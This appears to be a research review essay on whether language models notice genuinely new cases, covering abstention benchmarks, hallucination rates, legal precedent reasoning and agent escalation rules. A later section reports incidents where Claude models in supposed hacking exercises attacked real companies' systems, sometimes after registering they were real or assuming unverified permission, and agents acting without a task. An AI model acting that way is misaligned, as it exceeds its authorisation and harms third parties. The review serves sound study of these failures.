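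Models' answers about novelty depend heavily on how they are asked. Zyskind gave models questions that had been studied and altered versions that had not, but withheld the papers that answered the originals. The models' estimates of how likely each question was to have been studied before separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84, while their novelty ratings on a five-point scale reached only 0.52. A low novelty rating would therefore be poor evidence that a model treats a question as old.

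A model could still remember the paper that answers a question, even when that paper is missing. Astra judged that the question had been studied in 92% of cases when it could name the paper in a separate test, and in 21% when it couldn't. The groups were small (26 and 14 questions), but the results suggest that Astra's judgement drew on its memory of particular papers. Relying on such memories wouldn't work well for the shop, because a model may have trained on hundreds of refund requests without being able to name one.

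Zyskind's test is also about whether a question is new to science, which differs from whether it is new to the model. On an older collection of research ideas, the models classified 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel as already studied, compared with 28% of those rated least novel, probably because the models had trained on papers that came out of the best ideas. Classifying such an idea as already studied is wrong about the research that existed when the idea was submitted, but may be right about what the model has seen.

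### Training and the decision to abstain

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this on 20 collections with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. They fall into six groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
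- questions that depend on personal views
- questions that lack a necessary fact
- questions whose intention is unclear

One example question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions like this by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. Another model marked the responses, and its marks matched human labels 88% of the time.

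Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training for extended reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24% on average in two models compared with the versions they were built from, though it improved their accuracy on answerable problems. The reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite, sometimes after the model had invented the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

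Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in reasoning training makes models less likely to abstain. This training often rewards answers that a program can check, so a model gains nothing by pointing out that a question has no answer. In a model with published intermediate versions, abstention fell after this stage of training. An instruction that listed the situations in which to abstain raised the rate again, so part of the failure came from how the models had learned to respond when uncertain. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

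### Why some models guess more than others

Newer models still differ enormously in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* originally had 6,000 questions, and an October 2026 revision removed those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

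H = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows its limits. The small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model with a high rate can still know a lot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy despite its high rate.

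Training policy alone could produce large differences. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns nothing, a model with a probability p of being right gains by answering when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model trying to maximize its expected score should always guess when there is no penalty for wrong answers. It should answer only above 50% confidence if wrong answers lose 1 point, and only above 90% if they lose 9. Two models that know their own limits equally well would therefore hallucinate at very different rates under different penalties. The steering experiments on Gemma support this, since they changed how often the model refused without changing what it knew.

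The figures do contain some evidence of self-knowledge. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. If this is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon's score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. By the same calculation, Opus 5.5, with a score of 48, answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

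When Carbon answered, it was right about 93% of the time. If it had declined questions at random, it would have needed to know the answers to about 93% of the whole set, but the highest accuracy on the leaderboard is 68%. So it must have been more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. It could do this by sensing what it knows or just by judging how obscure a question looks, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

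### Why uncertainty is a poor substitute for novelty

A model can be unsure about very familiar things, so its doubt doesn't necessarily mean that a case is new. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came, while the courier's record shows that it was delivered. The shop's model may have processed thousands of these disputes and still be unable to tell who is right. More training on similar cases would teach it that they are hard to settle, so its doubt would be justified.

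AbstentionBench contains many questions of this kind. Moral dilemmas, for example, have no agreed answer, but people have written about them for centuries. Models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows, and they abstained almost perfectly on one collection of these. This may be because their training texts often describe those questions as unanswered.

The supplier's request has the opposite problem. If the model misclassifies it as an ordinary refund, it may give "pay" a probability of 0.998, and even a rule that requires 90% confidence would allow the payment.

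That confidence could also be well calibrated, which is the usual test of honesty about uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the model pays 10,000 requests with 99.8% confidence in each, and the only ones it should not have paid are the 20 from suppliers. It is right 9,980 times, so its calibration is perfect even though it is wrong about every supplier.

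Teaching models to abstain on AbstentionBench's questions wouldn't necessarily help either, because the supplier's request has a definite answer, and the account record and supply contract contain everything the model needs to find it.

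## Legal precedent and the case that does not fit

To answer the supplier's request correctly, the model has to recognize that the shop's earlier refunds don't govern it, even though the request looks just like them. Judges face the same problem whenever a lawyer cites an old decision in a new dispute. The common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and many other countries, has the most developed account of when a similarity between two cases matters.

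A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. Under the doctrine of stare decisis, courts must follow the rulings in earlier cases with similar facts. No two cases have identical facts, so a lawyer whose client would lose under a precedent tries to distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another outcome. The difference has to bear on the reasons for the earlier decision. If a shop gave one customer a refund for a cracked blue kettle, it can't refuse the next customer because their cracked kettle is red, but it can refuse a customer who cracked theirs by dropping it.

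Lawyers call a case that no precedent governs a case of first impression. In *E. I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers flew over a chemical plant that du Pont was building in Texas and took pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could reveal a secret process. The photographers argued that they had not trespassed, broken any other law or betrayed a confidence. The federal appeals court acknowledged that Texas courts had never faced the question, then reasoned from general principles that aerial photography was an improper way to obtain du Pont's secret.

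In a case of first impression, no ruling settles the question, but the court can still draw on decisions from elsewhere and on looser analogies. A question already decided in Ohio may be new in Texas, so whether a case is one of first impression depends on which decisions count as precedents.

### Comparing cases by their factors

Researchers began to formalise this kind of argument long before language models existed. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO compared disputes over trade secrets, such as a formula that a former employee takes to a competitor. Its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s, describes each dispute by which of 26 factors are present. A factor is a stereotyped fact pattern that tends to favour one side. For example, one factor favours the plaintiff because the defendant bribed an employee, and another favours the defendant because the plaintiff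 revealed the information in public.

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's way of comparing cases into formal definitions. A case is a pair C = (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winner, either the plaintiff or the defendant. Each factor f favours one side, s(f). The precedent has factors F₂ and winner o₂, while the new case has factors F₁ and no winner yet. A factor is a distinction if it meets either of these conditions:

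- f ∈ F₂, f ∉ F₁ and s(f) = o₂
- f ∈ F₁, f ∉ F₂ and s(f) ≠ o₂

Either the winning side in the precedent had a strength that is missing from the new case, or the new case has a point for the losing side that was missing from the precedent.

Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent won after taking security measures and making the defendant sign a nondisclosure agreement. The plaintiff in the new case also took security measures, but had no such agreement and disclosed the information to outsiders.

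| Factor | Favours | Precedent (plaintiff won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Present | Absent |
| Security measures | Plaintiff | Present | Present |
| Disclosure to outsiders | Defendant | Absent | Present |

The agreement meets the first condition because it helped the winner in the precedent and is absent from the new case. The disclosure meets the second because it helps the side that lost the precedent and was absent from that case. Both cases have security measures, so these are not a distinction.

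Some differences between a new case and a precedent are not grounds for distinguishing them. If the new defendant had also bribed an employee, the new plaintiff would have a stronger claim than the old one in that respect, so the bribe would be no reason to depart from the precedent.

### Which distinctions matter

CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy because a list of distinctions doesn't settle whether the precedent still applies. Factors are evidence about broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and those concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret.

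Each link is either strong or weak, and a path is strong only if all its links are. A factor gives its side effective support on a concern if it has a strong path to that concern. A weak path is also enough, unless it is blocked by a factor for the other side that has a strong path to the same concern in the same case.

Let K be the set of concerns on which a distinction gives its side effective support, and K′ the set on which the other case gives that same side effective support. A lawyer can emphasise the distinction if K includes a concern outside K′, because the other case then has a gap. The opposing lawyer can downplay it if K and K′ have a concern in common, because the other case then has a substitute. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it. This amounts to

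K ≠ ∅ and K ∩ K′ = ∅

Suppose the nondisclosure agreement is strong evidence that the plaintiff tried to keep the secret and that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, while security measures are strong evidence only of the plaintiff's efforts. The defendant's lawyer can emphasise the missing agreement by arguing that the new defendant had no notice that the information was confidential. The plaintiff's lawyer can downplay it by arguing that the security measures show the same determination to protect the secret. The missing agreement is therefore not significant by this definition.

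A judge might disagree, because proof of the plaintiff's efforts would be a poor substitute if the dispute depended on what the defendant knew. A program can use the definition to compute an answer, but the definition lets a single substitute on any concern cancel a distinction, without weighing one concern against another.

The plaintiff's lawyer, however, cannot downplay the disclosure to outsiders, because the precedent has no factor in the defendant's favour and K′ is therefore empty. The disclosure is significant if it effectively supports the defendant on any concern.

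Disclosure to outsiders can also change how much the missing agreement matters. Suppose the security measures were only weak evidence of the plaintiff's efforts, while the disclosure was strong evidence against them. The disclosure would then block the security measures from substituting for the agreement, and the missing agreement would matter too. Whether one difference matters can depend on another, so a model can't simply check the differences one at a time against a list of important ones.

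### How well models compare cases

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on three tasks with 253 instances each. A program generated pairs of cases with four factors per case and computed the correct answers from the definitions. The easiest task was to list all the distinctions. In the next, the model received one distinction and the hierarchy and had to judge the distinction's role. The hardest task was to find every significant distinction. The prompts included the definitions and a solved example.

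All six models listed the distinctions perfectly. The table gives their accuracy on the other two tasks.

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 30.04% | 0.00% |

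The last column looks worse than it is because an answer earned credit only if the whole set was right. The reasoning version of Qwen3 judged individual distinctions correctly 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right only 38% of the time, which is close to its actual 34%.

The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 72%, or 52% if the two cases have eight distinctions, the maximum. It scored 23%, so all-or-nothing marking alone doesn't explain the drop. The cases may have been harder because the generator tailored them to each task, or GPT-5 may have lost track when it had to make all the judgements together.

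The perfect scores on listing show that these models could find the differences between two cases when the facts were given as labels. They made their errors when deciding which differences mattered. Similarly, in the paired medical cases, models often mentioned the decisive line in a patient's history but still gave the old diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently reasoned for longer when they were wrong. On the task about the role of one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens for right answers on both of the harder tasks, so "consistently" is too strong. Hard instances probably also take longer and produce more errors, in which case the extra reasoning results from the difficulty and doesn't cause the errors.

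All six models date from 2025. The rules are exact enough for a short program to apply, so a current agent that can write and run code might well solve all three tasks that way. This would be useful, but only where someone has already supplied the factors, the hierarchy and the rules.

### Whether models represent the factors

A lawyer usually gets a story and has to find the legal factors in it. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked for signs that models do this internally. They trained probes on the activations of three small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and one from Gemma 2.

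Another language model wrote most of the nearly 8,000 short passages, each built around one of CATO's factors or around none. One passage illustrated an absence of security measures by describing a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Two more models checked the labels, and a human check confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages.

In every model, the probes identified all 26 factors almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new passages. Single features from sparse autoencoders scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at the best of three layers. Five features chosen at random scored only 0.53 to 0.58 on average.

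However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of words was nearly perfect too. The passages about each factor evidently shared enough vocabulary to identify it, so the probes may have detected the wording rather than the legal pattern. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest using passages that change the facts but not the wording, such as security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. The supplier's refund example has the same form, since an ordinary request comes from the wrong person.

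Results for two CATO factors suggest that such passages could be difficult. One factor covers information that someone could learn by taking a product apart, and the other covers information that the defendant did learn that way. In the smallest model, the same single feature was best for both factors, while the larger Qwen3 model had a separate best feature for each. The smallest model may still have told the factors apart by combining several features, but a monitor that used only the best one could confuse them.

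### Arguing without a precedent

A program can also generate cases with no available precedent. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write a short exchange between lawyers. The plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites another, and the plaintiff replies. In 30 of the test sets, the new case shared no factor with either precedent. The researchers instructed the models to write a fixed sentence and stop if they found no common factor.

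GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30 sets, QwQ-32B in 17 and Llama 4 Maverick in 15. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stopped in 7, and Llama 3 70B in 1. The other three models never stopped. In one response, the smaller DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should first look for common factors and stop if there were none, but then argued from two factors that it wrongly claimed the cases shared. When GPT-4o failed to stop, it cited real facts of the new case as if they were an argument from precedent, and hardly ever invented facts.

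GPT-4o's score of 87% didn't carry over to a similar test. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) used 90 sets with no common factors and shorter cases, which should have made the comparison easier. GPT-4o scored 0% because it never abstained, even when the prompt emphasised abstaining if there were no grounds for an argument. The two scores differ so much on nearly the same task that neither is a reliable measure of the model's ability to tell that a precedent is missing.

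Courts rely on the opposing lawyer to expose a bad analogy. But when Zhang and Ashley had two agents argue opposing sides, abstention stayed below 7% for all four models. A separate agent that checked the argument against the factors and could end the argument raised abstention to 88% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only to 13% for GPT-4o. The check doesn't seem to have stopped many valid arguments, because the models still used at least 88% of the available facts on cases with common factors.

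These tests are a simplified version of a case of first impression. The instruction warns the model that there may be no common factor, and the model only has to compare labels to find out. A real court also can't stop after finding no precedent. It has to decide the case on other grounds, as the judges did with the aerial photographs.

Training may make abstention more dependable. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) worked on reward models, which score possible answers during a language model's training. They used 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a set of ten legal passages. In half of the sets, they had removed the passage with the answer and everything else on its topic, so a good reward model should prefer an answer that abstains.

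The best training mix raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained baseline. Models trained mainly on Victorian law also improved on American legal questions, so they probably learned something more general than which Victorian questions to decline. But it is easier to notice that the relevant passage is missing than to notice that a relevant-looking passage doesn't govern the case.

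### False analogy and false novelty

A person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One rule gives 30 days for ordinary civil appeals, but another gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this example in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* to explain "near-miss authority", a real and relevant source that governs a slightly different situation. An answer that cites the 30-day rule would pass a check that the source exists and concerns appeal deadlines, but it could lead someone to give up on day 40 with 20 days left to appeal.

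This error is a false analogy because the model applies a rule or precedent to a case it doesn't govern. As with the kettle, the identity of one party changes the answer. The opposite error, false novelty, is treating a case as new when an existing rule or precedent covers it.

The trade-secret tests contain an example of false novelty. The new defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, and gpt-oss-120b judged this difference from the precedent significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the plaintiff on the same issues. But the earlier defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported the plaintiff on one of those issues, the use of improper means. The model missed that this fact could stand in for the identical product, so it overstated the importance of the difference.

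In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models could tell that a precedent was no longer binding. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, and gave the models the full text of the later decision.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled case or cases 73% of the time. When asked to confirm that one decision had overruled another, it replied "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs, although the text contained the answer. GPT-5 replied "unknown" only 3 times but wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings. Models could verify the invented facts about drugs and diseases before they could produce them, but Gemini was better at naming overruled cases than at confirming overrulings. Its "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the information.

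GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions. It named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of the pairs in which the later decision dated from 1954 or after, but for only 6 of the 17 pairs from 1810 to 1881. Overruling meant much the same in both periods, so the unfamiliar language of the older decisions seems to have caused the difference, although 17 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

A model that refuses every legal question avoids false analogies but withholds answers that the law clearly supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want tests to give credit for responses between a plain answer and a refusal. A model could state the 30-day rule with its exception, or ask who the other party was. Where no authority settles the question, it could argue for extending an existing rule, as long as it doesn't present the extension as settled law. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scoring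 on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the pilot doesn't show how often models draw false analogies or refuse questions they should answer.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested how strongly precedent influences GPT-4o, using a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to professional judges and law students. Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was also true of the students. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran could not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing the prompt.

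Responding strongly to precedent is good if the precedent fits the case. The experiment varied whether the lower court had followed precedent but not whether the precedent fitted, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would have noticed a poor fit. The judges' sympathy may have been simple bias, but discomfort with a result can also prompt a judge to look for ways the case differs from the precedent. A model without this discomfort, or something equivalent, needs another reason to look for those differences.

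A model that cites a precedent may not have relied on it to reach its decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns against treating models' legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning. Researchers can learn more by changing the precedent and checking whether the decision changes, as Posner and Saran did.

### Facts with no entry in the list

CATO's definitions apply only to the 26 factors on its list. A fact that isn't on the list can't belong to F₁ or F₂, so it can't be a distinction, however decisive it is.

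CATO's factor for invasive techniques covers photographs taken from an aeroplane. But a list of factors drawn up before 1970 might have included only trespass, bribery and broken promises. Anyone using that list to describe du Pont's case would have had to omit the aeroplane or classify it under the closest factor, so the comparison with earlier cases would have left out the fact that made the case new.

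The same thing would happen at the shop if its factors for refunds were damage on arrival, a claim within 30 days, proof of purchase and damage caused by the customer. The supplier's request would have the same factors as an ordinary one, so a model that lists distinctions perfectly would correctly list none. Adding a factor for claimants who owe the cost of the defect would make the distinction obvious, but someone would have to notice the problem before adding it.

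In all these tests, the researchers chose the factors in advance, so the model didn't have to notice them itself. Zhang and Ashley concede in their study of abstention that real legal reasoning often involves factors nobody has listed. A perfect score on listing distinctions is therefore no evidence that a model would notice a new kind of fact. The task of finding the significant distinctions mainly tests whether a model can apply a complicated set of rules, so a low score on it isn't evidence that the model would miss such a fact.

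Researchers could get closer by describing cases in ordinary prose, giving the model a list of 25 of CATO's 26 factors, and asking whether the list leaves out anything important. This would test whether the model can identify a factor outside the categories in its prompt. The omitted factor wouldn't be new to the model, though, because its training data surely included all of CATO's factors.

Real decisions would make a better test, because judges often state that a case is one of first impression. Researchers could collect decisions published after a model's training ended, some with such a statement and some with a governing precedent, and match them by court and subject. The model would receive the facts and the earlier decisions, but not the judgment, and would have to identify the governing precedent or explain why there is none. With both kinds of case, researchers could count false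 analogies and false novelties separately.

Even then, the model may have already seen a question that is new to one court, so the researchers would have to search for decisions from other states and separately analyse the cases whose question had already been answered there. They would also need lawyers to check whether each explanation identifies the fact that makes the case new.

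## Agents in unfamiliar situations and when they should refer a case to a person

When a chatbot misapplies a precedent, someone can still check its answer before acting on it, but an agent may pay a claim, cancel a booking or delete a file before anyone has read its reasoning. In 2026, several agents broke into real companies' systems during what their prompts described as exercises. The records of those runs are detailed enough to examine whether the models failed to notice that the systems were real, or noticed and carried on.

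### Exercises that turned out to be real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which a Claude model was taking a test of hacking skills. The model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The prompts described a simulation without internet access and didn't list which systems the exercise covered. A configuration error had left the internet open, and over seven runs the models attacked outsiders' systems.

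Anthropic suspects that training may encourage this mistake. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will often be right. The incidents had the tools, wording and goal of an ordinary exercise, but the machines belonged to people who hadn't agreed to take part. The supplier's refund is a similar case. However, nobody has ruled out that training contained similar cases, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

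Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, mostly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognized that they were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether they were real in the remaining 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because only the copies were asked directly whether the results were real.

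Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, after editing the preceding result to look more real. The edit raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without it. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from following its original route, but the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

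So Mythos 5 could register the evidence and still not act on it. An unreleased research model had more trouble with recognition. It spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time.

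Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, with a name nearly identical to the fictional one in the exercise, but assumed that the company had agreed to the test. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model continued in 67% of replays with that evidence and 69% without it. When a notice said that access was not permitted, it continued in 23% of replays, and in nearly all of those it read data rather than altering it. When the user's message firmly prohibited access, it never continued.

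Opus 4.7 therefore recognised only part of the new situation. It recognised that the target was real, but not that the owner had never given permission, the fact that determined what it was allowed to do. In replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts, using a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes invents content, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

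Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that had deliberately enabled internet access for its own test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test as a simulation. In the simulation, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, although Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

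In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so these results don't measure how often they would mistake a real environment for a fake one.

### Carrying on without a task

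Agents in much simpler settings also carry on when they shouldn't. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took snapshots from the middle of runs in three text-based environments: a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept the rest of the context, including the earlier actions. The prompt allowed the agent to ask a question instead of acting. Each model gave ten responses to each of 400 snapshots, and the table shows how often each model acted.

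| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

A model can recognize that "xxxx" is not a task without a subtle sense of novelty. Whether the situation suggested a next step mattered more. In the household, an agent that has picked up an object and walked to a shelf will probably put the object there. GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in snapshots like this, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

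Some of these actions, such as opening a cupboard, are harmless, but a purchase is harder to defend. The models may have been able to guess the goal from the earlier steps, although the researchers checked the snapshots for such hints. Some responses noted that the task was missing, but the models acted anyway.

The researchers suspect that training on recorded runs contributes to this. The next action is often predictable from the previous ones, so a model can learn to produce it without consulting the task. They fine-tuned seven smaller models on such runs, then swapped in a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. Training a model to restate the task first didn't eliminate the problem. In one example, the model wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but it then put the phone it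 was holding in a drawer.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can tell when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is sound and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a contradictory record or a broken tool. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

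The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. One cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller without a flight. Late recognition is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because an agent may be unable to undo its actions.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in programming and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person for them. Four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The drop overstates how often they missed a gap, because a single missed gap fails the task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of finding each of four gaps would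 find all four only 41% of the time. The real agents did much worse than this hypothetical one. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 found 23%.

Both tests concern information that is missing, contradictory or out of reach. An agent working on the supplier's request would not run into any of these problems.

### When a referral is worth its cost

An agent that asks a person about every case saves no work, so it needs a rule for when to escalate, or pass the decision to a person. Suppose an insurer's agent settles burst-pipe claims by following the outcomes of the most similar past claims. One claimant sold the house a week before the pipe burst but forgot to cancel the policy. The photographs and the plumber's bill match hundreds of paid claims, so the agent could approve this one even though the claimant no longer owned the house.

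Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, while escalating costs R. The agent should therefore escalate when

(1 − p)E > R, or p < 1 − R/E

If an error costs $500 and a review costs $20, the agent should escalate any claim on which its chance of error is above 20/500, or 4%. This threshold is correct only if reviewers make no mistakes, but they do. If a reviewer is wrong with probability r, the agent should escalate when (1 − p − r)E > R, where p is the probability that the agent is right, E is the cost of an error and R is the cost of a review. At the costs above, a review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 4 percentage points.

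In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derived the first version of this rule and tested whether models follow it. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or readers found a comment toxic. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or refer the case to a person.

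All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. GPT-5 mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5 nano at 91%. Two models escalated more than half the time even at a stated accuracy close to 100%, according to the trend line fitted to their decisions. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how much accuracy it required.

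DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy by comparing how often they escalated with and without the accuracy figure. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5 mini looked well calibrated on average, with estimated confidence of 80% and actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

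The researchers then told two models that an error costs four times as much as a review. At that ratio, a model should refer a case to a person when its expected accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often the models followed this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
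| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, including on a kind of decision it had not trained on. Without the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% because the model made one up. These are small or older models, and a frontier model might be able to do the arithmetic without training. But in a structurally new case, no accurate figure for p is available. A statistic such as "the insurer paid 97% of claims like this one" describes the ordinary claims that the new one resembles.

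Suppose the agent is 97% confident in its decision on every claim but right on only 60% of structurally new ones. It calculates an expected loss of $15 (3% of the $500 cost of an error), which is less than the $20 cost of a review, so it acts without one. On a new claim, the true expected loss is $200 (40% of $500). If 100 of 10,000 claims are new, the agent makes 40 errors on them at a cost of $20,000, while reviewing all 100 would have cost $2,000. If it is right on 97% of the ordinary claims, its overall calibration would still look almost perfect, as in the refund example.

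*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that can defer to a stronger one. It proves a limit on the losses from its escalation rule, and this limit depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimates of its own chance of success are.

The insurer could add a detector for new cases, but most of its flags would be false alarms, as they were for the refund requests. If the detector catches 80% of the 100 new claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, only 80 of its 1,070 flags, or about 7%, would be correct.

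A detector can be useful even if few of the claims it flags are new, because the escalation rule depends on the chance of error among flagged claims. Suppose the agent is wrong on 40% of new claims and 3% of ordinary ones, whether or not the detector flags them. About 5.8% of its decisions on flagged claims are then wrong, which is above the 4% threshold, so reviewing them is worthwhile. If the agent is wrong on only 1% of ordinary claims, the figure falls to 3.9%, just below the threshold. Halving the false alarms would then raise it to 6.4%. A more accurate agent therefore needs a more precise detector, because reviewing a false alarm is less likely to catch an error.

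### A theory of asking for help

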